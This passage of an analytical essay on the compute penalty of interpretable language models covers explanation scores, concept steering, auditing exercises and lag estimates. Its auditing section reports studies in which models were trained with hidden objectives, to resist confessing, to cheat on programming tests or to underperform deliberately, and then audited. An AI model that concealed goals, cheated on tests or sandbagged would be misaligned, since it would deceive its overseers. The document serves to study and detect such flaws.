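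The same idea could improve on concept contribution. Someone could run Steerling-8B with only the vector k from its known concepts, measure the loss, and convert that loss into compute with a scaling law for diffusion models. The result would be the explained compute of the known concepts alone. Unlike concept contribution, it would fall if the residual or the unknown concepts determined which word the model gave the highest probability. It would still depend on the known concepts meaning what their names suggest.

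### Automated explanations

Korznikov and colleagues took another approach with their sparse neurons. A language model explains each neuron, and the score depends on how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activity on other text. Averaging over many neurons gives a score for the whole model.

A good explanation must cover the cases where the neuron is active (*recall*) and exclude the cases where it isn't (*precision*). Gao and colleagues describe a feature that became active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave the explanation "stop" a good score because it covered every such case, even though it also covered many others. The problem gets worse as features become more specific, because a broad explanation then includes more false cases. Checking precision with a large language model was too expensive in 2024, so the team instead used a program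 whose explanations are short patterns of words.

Allowing more features to be active at once made them harder to explain with word patterns, but made it easier to find a single feature for a known concept, such as sentiment. The team tested for known concepts with 61 classification tasks, on which the autoencoder's features did substantially better than a simple baseline, the individual channels of GPT-2's residual stream.

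Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim apply automated explanation to single weights. For each weight, a language model writes up to 100 short Python rules for when deleting the weight matters. A typical rule is that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

They then test each rule in both directions. *Recovery* is the share of the damage that disappears when they restore the weight only where the rule applies. *Inverse* is the share that disappears when they restore it everywhere else. The rule's score is

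score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If the recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2, the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens. The second condition excludes rules that score high by applying to nearly all tokens.

The result depends greatly on how strictly the rule is tested. To pass the test in the table's last column, a rule must have a high average score on ten new text samples, reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

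| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so they make the fairest comparison. The sparse one has about twice as many interpretable weights under the test on one new sample and more than six times as many under the strictest test. The ICML 2026 abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which matches the column for one new sample. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's own abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which doesn't match any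 column. Anyone who quotes a rate should therefore name the test that produced it.

The rates also depend on the language model that writes the rules. Changing it moved them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Stronger language models identified more weights as interpretable, so a network's score could rise from one year to the next just because the model explaining it had improved.

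Even a reliable rule is only a partial explanation, because it predicts when a weight matters but not what the weight does there. The rules mostly refer to one token or its neighbours, so they can't describe weights that respond to meaning or to something much earlier in the text. The true share of understandable weights could therefore be higher. In one neuron that responds to numbers, the method found separate roles for the weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, which a single label for the neuron would have hidden.

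Dense models are a useful control for such scores, but a network with random weights would be a stricter one. Drori cites earlier work on vision in which masking parts of a random network was enough to make it perform well. Explanations could also score well on a random network. A neuron in an untrained language model may respond strongly to a few tokens by chance, and a list of those tokens would predict its activity well, although the network has learned nothing. The informative measure is therefore the trained network's score minus the random network's score.

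### When developers train on the score

In Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, the known concepts are terms in the sum that produces each logit, so changing a concept's activation changes the logit unless the concept's vector happens to have no effect on that word. This makes one objection to the model, raised in a forum post, partly wrong as stated. The objection is that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions.

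A better version of the objection is that training to predict text can push a concept's activation to carry information beyond its label, a problem known as *concept leakage*. For example, a model might use small differences in the "football" activation to record whether a passage is formal. The activation would still match the football label, so concept loss would stay low, but the label would no longer describe everything the activation represents. Madsen and colleagues try to limit leakage by using the true labels in place of the model's predictions for part of training.

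The objection applies more strongly to some of the four scores than to others. The model is trained directly to reduce concept loss and independence loss. Contribution improves indirectly, because another objective trains the unknown concepts to account for what would otherwise be left in the residual. Alignment is the most independent evidence, because no objective compares a concept's vector with the words in its name. Training probably still raises alignment somewhat, since using the true labels while predicting text should push each concept's vector towards words that are common in passages with that label.

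Madsen and colleagues reply that each of the three trained properties is a necessary condition for the architecture to be "working as built", which is a good reason to measure them. Independence loss rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's pretraining, even though the model was being trained to reduce it, and this led the team to a fault in the training schedule. A bad score on a trained property is strong evidence of a problem, but a good score is much weaker evidence that people can understand the model. Testing on new text rules out memorisation but not leakage, since a model can use a concept in the same misleading way on every text.

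Training on a score also makes it a poor basis for comparing designs. A model trained to reduce concept loss would score better on it than a weight-sparse model that might be more readable by other standards. Circuit size has the same problem to a lesser degree. Gao and colleagues train for few nonzero weights, not for small circuits on their 20 tasks, but they used circuit size to judge which changes to their method were improvements, and choosing among many designs by one score has some of the same effect as training on it.

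Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to increase the share of weights with reliable explanations. This might make networks more readable, or it might make weights easy to describe with short Python rules while the harder parts of the computation move into combinations of weights. To tell which had happened, a developer would need a different test that wasn't used to train the model or choose its design.

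## Testing interpretability by what people can do with a model

Automatic scores are only indirect evidence that people understand a model. A more direct approach is to give someone the model and a task, and treat the model as interpretable to the degree that they can predict what it will do, find a fault in it or change its behaviour as intended. Such tests are slower than automatic scores, but researchers can use the same test on very different designs. For example, investigators can search for a fault in a weight-sparse model just as they would in a model with a concept module, even though the weight-sparse model has no concept loss.

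### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with a model's help. In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people, often without special training, do a simplified task. A *functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity, and involves no people. All the automatic scores, including circuit size, are functionally grounded.

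Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a stand-in for interpretability, such as circuit size, most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. For circuit size, this would mean showing that people can predict or repair a model better when its circuits are smaller. They suggest several simplified tasks for these experiments. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. Experimenters can also ask people which of two explanations is better, but people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them do anything.

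Guide Labs used this simplified kind of test to study its concept names. Madsen and colleagues took 100 concepts and showed nine annotators the words most typical of passages labelled with each one. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and were incoherent in 17 per cent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and two kinds of deliberately wrong name 2.72 and 2.08. This is good evidence that the names fit the labelled text. But the annotators never saw Steerling-8B's activations or outputs, so the study doesn't test whether people can use the concepts to understand the model.

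Evaluations with real users and real tasks are much rarer. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) says this is because they take time and each one is specific to an application.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Tests with people can contradict what designers expect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features of an apartment, and they saw either its formula or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models were about equally accurate and gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary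 apartments, so differences between the first four groups came from how the model was presented.

Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, as expected. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, even though following the model would have made their own estimates more accurate.

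The last apartment, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overvalued this apartment. People who could see the formula corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held up in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national median.

The likely cause was information overload. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A readable model can be easier to predict even though its mistakes are harder to catch, and its presentation can determine which effect matters more.

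The effect of even a single design feature depends on the task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to identify the more accurate of two models and found no evidence that the number of features made a difference. Both experiments used models far simpler than a language model, so the effect sizes probably don't carry over. But they give good reason to test separately how well people can predict a model's behavior and how well they can find its faults.

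### Changing Steerling-8B through its concepts

Madsen and colleagues tested whether they could use Steerling-8B's named concepts to change what it writes. They used a late pretraining checkpoint and 72 randomly chosen concepts. To steer the model towards a concept, they added that concept's vector to the transformer's internal state and let the model write 128 tokens. A language model then gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept was present and one for quality. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

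| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, pretrained model | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, pretrained model | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, pretrained model | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the additional training stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The last column is 2/(1/concept + 1/quality), which is low if either score is low. Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but it lowered the quality of the text so much that prompting was better overall. Prompting also works on an ordinary model, so the concept module gave no advantage on this test. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the team injected them. The team associates this problem with the less frequent concepts.

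The harmonic mean in the table is lenient because it combines the average concept score with the average quality score. If one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores the reverse, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither text is useful. When the team calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, steering the pretrained model scored 0.843 instead of 1.020.

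Most of the automatic measurements had looked good during pretraining. At its end, the concepts accounted for 85 per cent of a prediction by the contribution score, and their alignment with their names was 3.73 out of 5. These scores describe what a concept does to the prediction once it is active. Steering also requires the transformer to respond sensibly to an inserted vector, which it had never encountered in training, and the team thinks this is why steering failed. The failure therefore shows that someone may be able to read a concept's contribution without being able to control the model through it, but not that the module's breakdown of a prediction is wrong.

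The team responded by adding four short steering phases to the next stage of training. In each phase, the training program injected concepts at tokens labelled as expressing them, and trained the model to activate the injected concept and give more probability to words typical of it. In a trial on 10 billion tokens, the phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark scores almost unchanged. Without the phases, the score was still higher than the pretrained model's 1.020, so other changes to the training recipe must have helped too. The four phases used about 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.1 per cent of Steerling-8B's total, so this improvement in control took very little compute.

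In the final model, steering scored 1.148, slightly below the 1.156 that prompting scored on the earlier checkpoint. Prompting may also have improved by then, but the comparison after the additional training covers only steering. The alignment score barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.77, while the steering score rose by an eighth. A developer who measured interpretability by alignment would have missed most of this improvement. Alignment is also less independent evidence for the final model, because the steering phases trained each concept to promote its typical words.

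### Searching for planted flaws

In an auditing exercise, the organisers train a flaw into a model and test whether investigators who don't know what it is can identify it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams of people examine a model with a hidden objective, and three of them identified the objective. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that the same people can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer.

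Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The combinations gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

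With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which required no access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but on models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

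These results depend on the agent's skill as an investigator as well as on the tools. In two thirds of the investigations where the agent could have the target model continue raw text, it never did so. False leads from other tools distracted it. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, which were directly relevant to the planted behaviour of cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

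Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, compared fairly readable models with opaque ones, all trained on data from stroke patients. The readable ones were logistic regressions and explainable boosting machines (which mostly add up a separate curve for each input), and the opaque ones were boosted decision trees and neural networks. All four kinds predicted about equally well. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra then audited the models by requesting predictions, without seeing inside them.

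GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same logistic regression, a readable model whose flaw was the smallest of its kind. Investigators in this experiment didn't need a readable model to find the flaws. But the flaws were large, the prompt described the three possible kinds of problem, and a script written by people who knew what to look for found all 24 flaws. The models also had only 25 inputs. A language model has far more possible inputs, so a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances may never show up in its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise in which access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

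An investigator can also find many flaws by reporting everything that looks odd. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 10 problems for each flawed model, nearly always with the planted flaw first, and 17 for each clean one. Of the reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the test that Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, while 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something that a later check didn't find in the model. A fair test should therefore include clean models and limit the number of reports.

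### Turning a test into a compute penalty

The success rate on such a test can replace s, the required level of interpretability in the compute penalty. The organisers first choose the flaws, the testers, their tools, the time they have and a pass mark. For example, testers might have to find 80 per cent of planted flaws and raise no more than one false alarm per model. Developers then train each design with several compute budgets. For each design, the organisers find the smallest budget that produces a model that reaches the target loss and passes the test, and use that budget to calculate the penalty.

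The test should use the models that reach the target loss, because a small model may pass easily while a larger model of the same design may be too complicated for the testers. If the success rate falls as models grow, a design may have no model that both reaches the target loss and passes the test, and its penalty is then infinite at that loss and pass mark.

The test also needs many different flaws. Repeating an audit of the same model may add little, since Liu and Yang's three audits of each flawed model always agreed on whether the flaw was present. Their 72 audits were therefore worth only about 24 independent ones. If testers would find 85 per cent of flaws in the long run, a test with 24 flaws has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, too large to tell whether a design meets a pass mark of 80 per cent. With 200 flaws, the margin is about 5 points. Planting flaws by brief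 fine-tuning makes this practical, because the organisers can make all the flawed copies from a single pretrained model.

### Why the ordinary model should take the same test

An ordinary model is already somewhat interpretable, because people can question it, study its behaviour on chosen inputs and apply post-hoc tools such as sparse autoencoders. If it passes the test with this help, the penalty at that pass mark is one before counting the compute used for the tools, because the ordinary model is the one that meets the requirement with the least training compute. If training a sparse autoencoder takes 5 per cent as much compute as training the model, the penalty is 1.05.

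Leaving the ordinary model out of the test could therefore greatly exaggerate the penalty. Suppose a weight-sparse model passes but needs 100 times the compute. That penalty is relevant only if the ordinary model fails. Liu and Yang's results show that an opaque model can do very well on a test that looks demanding. *Pando* (2026) gives similar evidence from 720 language models trained to follow hidden decision rules. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, prompting them worked at least as well as any method that examined their internals.

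Testers of the ordinary model should have the best available tools, for the same reason that a baseline needs proper tuning. Testers of the interpretable model should have these tools too, so that the comparison measures what the design adds. But more tools aren't always better, since some tools made the agent in AuditBench less successful. Testers could choose the best set of tools for each design by trying them on practice models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they refined their tools on 12 of their models before the full comparison.

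### How two designs can swap places

The table gives invented results for two tests. In the control test, people try to change which topics a model writes about without making the text worse. In the fault test, they search for a planted error in how the model writes code. All the models reach the same loss, and compute is shown relative to the ordinary model.

| Model | Compute | Success on control test | Success on fault test |
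|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with post-hoc tools | 1 | 72% | 66% |
| Concept module with a residual | 1.5 | 85% | 70% |
| Concept module without a residual | 12 | 90% | 82% |
| Mildly sparse weights | 6 | 75% | 84% |
| Very sparse weights | 40 | 81% | 95% |

With a pass mark of 80 per cent on the control test, the concept module has a penalty of 1.5 and sparse weights have a penalty of 40. On the fault test, the penalties are 12 for the concept module and 6 for sparse weights. The ranking reverses because the low-penalty concept module works well for changing topics but gives little information about how the transformer writes code, while even mild sparsity makes that computation easier to trace.

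A developer who needs a model that passes both tests would choose the concept module without a residual, which has a penalty of 12. If the pass mark were 65 per cent, the ordinary model would pass both tests and the penalty would be one. If it were 91 per cent on both, no model in the table would qualify.

### Testers, tasks and the way flaws are planted

One objection is that the result depends on who takes the test. Developers have usually spent months learning to read their own design, while outsiders may be seeing it for the first time. Giving all testers the same amount of training and assigning them to designs at random would reduce this problem. A design could also pass when testers have a day but fail when they have ten minutes. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone making a decision at a patient's bedside needs a different explanation from a scientist who has hours to study the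 model.

Choosing which tasks to include is harder. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well the method helped with the task. If a few underlying factors explained most of the results, a small set of tasks might be enough to predict the rest. Filling in such a table would take a lot of work, and measuring a compute penalty would also require testing each design at several sizes. For now, reporting separate penalties for prediction, fault-finding and control seems better than averaging them, because an average would hide reversals like the one above.

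Planted flaws may also differ from those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much a tool helps an AI predict a model's behaviour, describes it as unclear whether a tool that works on planted behaviours also works on natural ones. Even among planted behaviours, a tool's success rate depends heavily on how they were planted. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours.

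Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a gentler method but kept the same hidden rules. They then tested the *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into predicted words. Its ability to reveal the rules improved most in the models that had recovered most of their general ability. In another collection of 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. These results don't prove that the damage caused the tool to fail, but the possibility is a serious problem for comparing designs. If planting a flaw harms a sparse model more than a dense one, the test may measure the difference in damage instead of interpretability.

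Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the weights of the flawed model with those of the original, which restores some capability but weakens the flaw. This method would need adapting for weight-sparse models, because averaging two networks whose nonzero weights are in different positions produces a network with more nonzero weights. Whatever method they use, the organisers should check that every design shows the flaw equally often and has lost about the same amount of capability.

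### Interpreters that improve every year

Like the scores from automated explanations, success rates on these tests can rise just because the AI doing the interpreting has improved. Suppose a better interpreter adds 15 percentage points to every success rate in the invented table. The ordinary model then passes both tests, scoring 87 per cent on the control test and 81 per cent on the fault test. Although nobody has trained a new model, the penalty for passing both falls from 12 to 1.

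This fall is real for someone deciding which model to train now, because they can use the better interpreter, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether interpretable designs have improved. To separate the two effects, researchers can keep old models and retest them with the newer interpreter. Suppose a design scored 60 per cent one year and a newer version scores 85 per cent the next year with a newer interpreter. If the old version scores 78 per cent with the newer interpreter, the interpreter accounts for 18 of the 25 points and the design for 7.

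Testing new models with the old interpreter is also a useful check, but that interpreter has to remain available, so preferably its weights are published. The flaws have to stay secret or change every year, since a later interpreter's training data might include descriptions of them. At some point the interpreter may find nearly every flaw in every design, as GPT-6 Astra nearly did in Liu and Yang's experiment. The organisers then need flaws that are harder to find, and they can link the new test to the old one by giving both to the same models.

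An AI interpreter can also succeed without any person understanding the model. In each audit, GPT-6 Astra wrote a simplified formula for the model it examined. These formulas reproduced the models' predictions very accurately, but they had a median of 128 terms, and Liu and Yang concede that a clinician couldn't read one at a glance. To test human understanding, the organisers would have to give people the AI's description and see whether they could use it to predict or repair the model.

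## Tracking the gap over time

Three quantities can describe the gap between interpretable and ordinary models over time. The *penalty* compares the compute the two kinds of model need to reach a fixed capability, with the level of interpretability also held fixed. The *lag* is the time since ordinary models first had the capability that interpretable models have now. The *frontier difference* is how far the best ordinary model is ahead of the best interpretable one on a given date, usually in benchmark points.

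The three measures can change independently. If a company trained an interpretable model with ten times the compute of any earlier one, the frontier difference and the lag would shrink, but the penalty would stay the same because the design hadn't changed. If budgets stopped growing across the industry, a design's lag in months would grow even if its penalty stayed constant.

### Converting a penalty into a lag

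A penalty implies a lag if both kinds of model get the same budget. Suppose the largest training budgets grow 5-fold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability 3-fold a year. Last year's best ordinary model had a fifth of today's budget and got a third as much out of each operation, so a developer could match it today with a fifteenth of today's budget. An interpretable model with today's full budget and a penalty of 15 is exactly as capable as last year's model, so its lag is one year. In general,

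lag in years = ln(penalty) / ln(G)

where G is the yearly growth factor of effective compute, here 5 × 3 = 15. A 2-fold penalty gives a lag of about 3 months, a 100-fold penalty 1.7 years and a 1,000-fold penalty 2.6 years.

These lags are shorter than the roughly four and a half years calculated earlier for a 100-fold penalty. That calculation held compute constant and counted only better methods, whereas the leading developers also use more compute every year.

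The growth rates are uncertain, especially for algorithmic efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5-fold a year for the compute of the largest training runs and roughly 2- to 6-fold for algorithmic efficiency. The second range comes from a 2024 study and matches the confidence interval that Ho and colleagues published that year, so it is probably not independent evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute. The savings range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable. Short intervals between models can inflate the yearly rate. For example, a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart would count as 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

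*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post by a member of Gundlach's team, gives a low-end estimate of 1.6-fold a year for small models trained on fixed data. The table assumes throughout that budgets grow 5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | G | Lag for a 2-fold penalty | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8 | 4.0 months | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 15 | 3.1 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
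| 6-fold | 30 | 2.4 months | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 10-fold | 50 | 2.1 months | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

The lag changes less than the rates do, because the formula uses their logarithms. The rate should still match the measure of capability. A rate estimated from benchmarks suits a lag in benchmark scores, because those scores reflect improvements in data and post-training as well as in pretraining. The lower estimates suit a lag in loss.

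If spending grew more slowly, every lag in the table would be longer. With budgets growing only 2-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, a 100-fold penalty would mean a lag of 2.6 years instead of 1.7. Efficiency gains might slow too. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the apparent progress in methods came from growing budgets, since some methods save more compute at larger scale. If efficiency also grew only 2-fold a year, the same penalty would mean a lag of 3.3 years.

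### The budget gap

The best interpretable models are behind the best ordinary ones mainly because nobody has trained a large one. Madsen and colleagues used 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train Steerling-8B. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI marks this estimate as speculative, and it was the largest published as of September 2025. The *budget gap*, the ratio between the two, is therefore about 6,600. The gap had probably widened by the time Steerling-8B came out in 2026, since the largest training budgets had been growing 5-fold a year.

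When budgets differ, the lag depends on both factors:

lag in years = ln(penalty × budget gap) / ln(G)

With G = 15, a 6,600-fold budget gap alone gives a lag of 3.2 years. A design penalty of 2 would raise this to 3.5 years. An observer who saw an interpretable model 3.5 years behind the frontier could attribute about three months of the lag to its design, but only if she knew both budgets and the growth rate far more precisely than anyone does. An error of a factor of two in the estimate for Grok 4 would completely hide the design's effect.

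Ordinary models with small training budgets are also far behind the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5.5 scores 158. Two ordinary models from 2023 had training budgets close to Steerling-8B's. Qwen-7B, trained with 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, scores 106, and Baichuan-7B, trained with half as much compute, scores 90. Newer methods would do better with the same compute, but if an interpretable model with this budget scored 50 points below GPT-5.5, that would not be evidence of a large penalty for interpretability.

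Training compute doesn't determine the score at the top of the scale either. GPT-5 scores 150 and Grok 4 scores 147, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about an eighth as much training compute. The ratio of two models' training compute is therefore a poor estimate of the difference in their effective compute, and a worse estimate of the interpretability penalty.

### A moving baseline

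Even with equal budgets, an interpretable design can improve every year and still lose ground. If ordinary methods become g_U times more efficient each year and the interpretable design becomes g_I times more efficient, then after t years

penalty(t) = penalty(0) × (g_U / g_I)^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year for ordinary models and by a factor of 2 for the interpretable design, the penalty grows 1.5-fold a year. The table starts from a penalty of 2 and shows the compute needed for the same capability in each year, in arbitrary units.

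| Year | Ordinary model | Interpretable model | Penalty | Lag with equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 2 | 3.1 months |
| 1 | 33 | 100 | 3 | 4.9 months |
| 2 | 11 | 50 | 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 | 25 | 6.8 | 8.5 months |

After three years, the interpretable design needs an eighth of the compute it needed at the start. Its developers could truthfully report rapid progress, although the penalty has more than tripled. If they compared each new version with the ordinary model from year 0, the penalty would appear to fall from 2 to 0.25.

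To keep the penalty at 2, the developers would have to find another 1.5-fold improvement a year on their own. That would be hard for one team while the rest of the field is improving the baseline.

### Which designs inherit improvements

How fast the penalty changes depends largely on how much of that field-wide progress a design can use. A module added to a standard transformer should benefit from most of it. Steerling-8B trains on public text with AdamW, a standard optimiser, so its developers can switch to a better optimiser or better text as other developers do. They based the data mixture for the training stage after pretraining on that of OLMo 2, an ordinary open model, and that stage raised the average over seven benchmarks by ten percentage points. Steerling-8B's diffusion design also lets it store and reuse its work on earlier blocks of text, which is a common way to speed up ordinary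 transformers.

Inheriting some of these advances takes extra work. The concept module learns from labelled text, and Steerling-8B's corpus has 11 billion labelled passages. If someone publishes a better corpus, developers of ordinary models can train on it immediately, but Guide Labs has to label it first. Methods developed for next-token models may also not work for diffusion models, though a next-token model with the same concept module would avoid that problem.

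Faster dense multiplication on new chips speeds up the training of weight-sparse models only if the training multiplies the zeros too. Software that skips the zeros uses fewer operations but doesn't benefit from later gains in dense hardware. If the dense circuits on new chips become twice as fast and the other circuits don't improve, the penalty in chip-hours with this software doubles, while the penalty in operations stays the same.

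New optimisers could also be a problem for interpretable models. Muon, which came out of a public training contest, updates each weight matrix as a whole, making the directions of the update perpendicular to one another. Weight-sparse training then discards all but the largest weights, which might undo part of Muon's benefit. Testing this would take little compute.

Inheritance is easy to measure. If a new method makes the ordinary model 1.4 times as efficient and the interpretable one 1.2 times as efficient, the inherited share is ln(1.2)/ln(1.4), or 54 per cent. Averaging this share over a few dozen recent methods would help forecast the penalty before several years of data were available. A design that inherits 54 per cent of 3-fold yearly progress and has no improvements of its own improves 1.8-fold a year, so its penalty grows about 1.7-fold a year.

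### Why the published figures are not yet a trend

The penalties from earlier sections don't establish a trend over time, because the result depends on which 2025 estimate is used as the starting point. Going from the 100- to 1,000-fold estimate for weight-sparse transformers in 2025 to the "small" offset for concept modules in 2026 would suggest that the problem is nearly solved. But the penalties of 1.3 to 1.6 worked out for Monet, a design with separable experts, also come from a 2025 paper, and starting there would show no improvement.

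Neither line shows a meaningful trend, because the points differ in almost every respect. OpenAI's team measured readability by circuit size and trained on Python code. Guide Labs measured the use of named concepts and trained on web text. Monet's developers tested whether they could delete knowledge of one subject without harming the rest. The baselines ranged from a GPT-2-style model to a Llama-style one. Changing the design, score or baseline alone can move the penalty more than a year of real progress would.

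Establishing a trend requires at least two measurements of the penalty, at the same capability and on the same interpretability test. Even Guide Labs' two reports, from 2025 and 2026, don't provide these, since neither quantifies the penalty and the module seems to have changed between them.

### The lag of open-weight models as a precedent

Epoch AI already tracks a similar gap, between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. It found that the open-weight models were an average of three months behind from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months behind from January to May 2026.

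For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the open model with the highest ECI score so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test this, it repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and recalculates the scores, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This rule is lenient, and if the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months instead of four. That two-month difference is larger than the reported rise in the lag from three months to four.

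The frontier difference over the same months was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, roughly twice the measured lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a similar case from a separate tracker. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time scored 60. The frontier had jumped in between, and a lag doesn't measure the size of the latest jump.

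Points from different editions of an index may not be comparable. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a 7-point gap as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 table, those two models are less than 3 points apart, presumably because Epoch had re-estimated the scores. Anyone tracking interpretable models this way should recalculate the whole series with each new edition.

The lag also depends on the skill and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, gives 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. According to *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. Developers of interpretable models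 would also have an incentive to tune to public tests, both of capability and of interpretability.

Open models also show why a lag is weak evidence about a design. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how the developer trains it, so openness has a compute penalty of exactly one. Yet open models are four months behind, which at G = 15 corresponds to a factor of 15^(4/12), or about 2.5, in effective compute. Differences in budgets, staff and release timing must account for the whole gap.

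Epoch AI's method would work less well for interpretable models because there are so few of them. If the best one stays the same for a year while ordinary models keep improving, the lag grows by about a year, then drops suddenly when somebody trains a bigger one. With one or two releases a year, changes in the lag would mostly reflect whether somebody had the money for a training run.

### Training-speed contests

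Public contests come closer to measuring a penalty, because they set a fixed target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 nats on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Each record comes with its code.

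An interpretable track would keep the same text and target loss and add only one rule, that entries must also pass a test of interpretability. The current penalty would be the compute used by the best interpretable entry divided by the compute used by the best ordinary entry. The target could also be a score on downstream tasks. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) describes a contest for models that make predictions from tables, where entries have to reach a fixed accuracy score on a set of such tasks. The contest's record is 81 times faster than its starting point.

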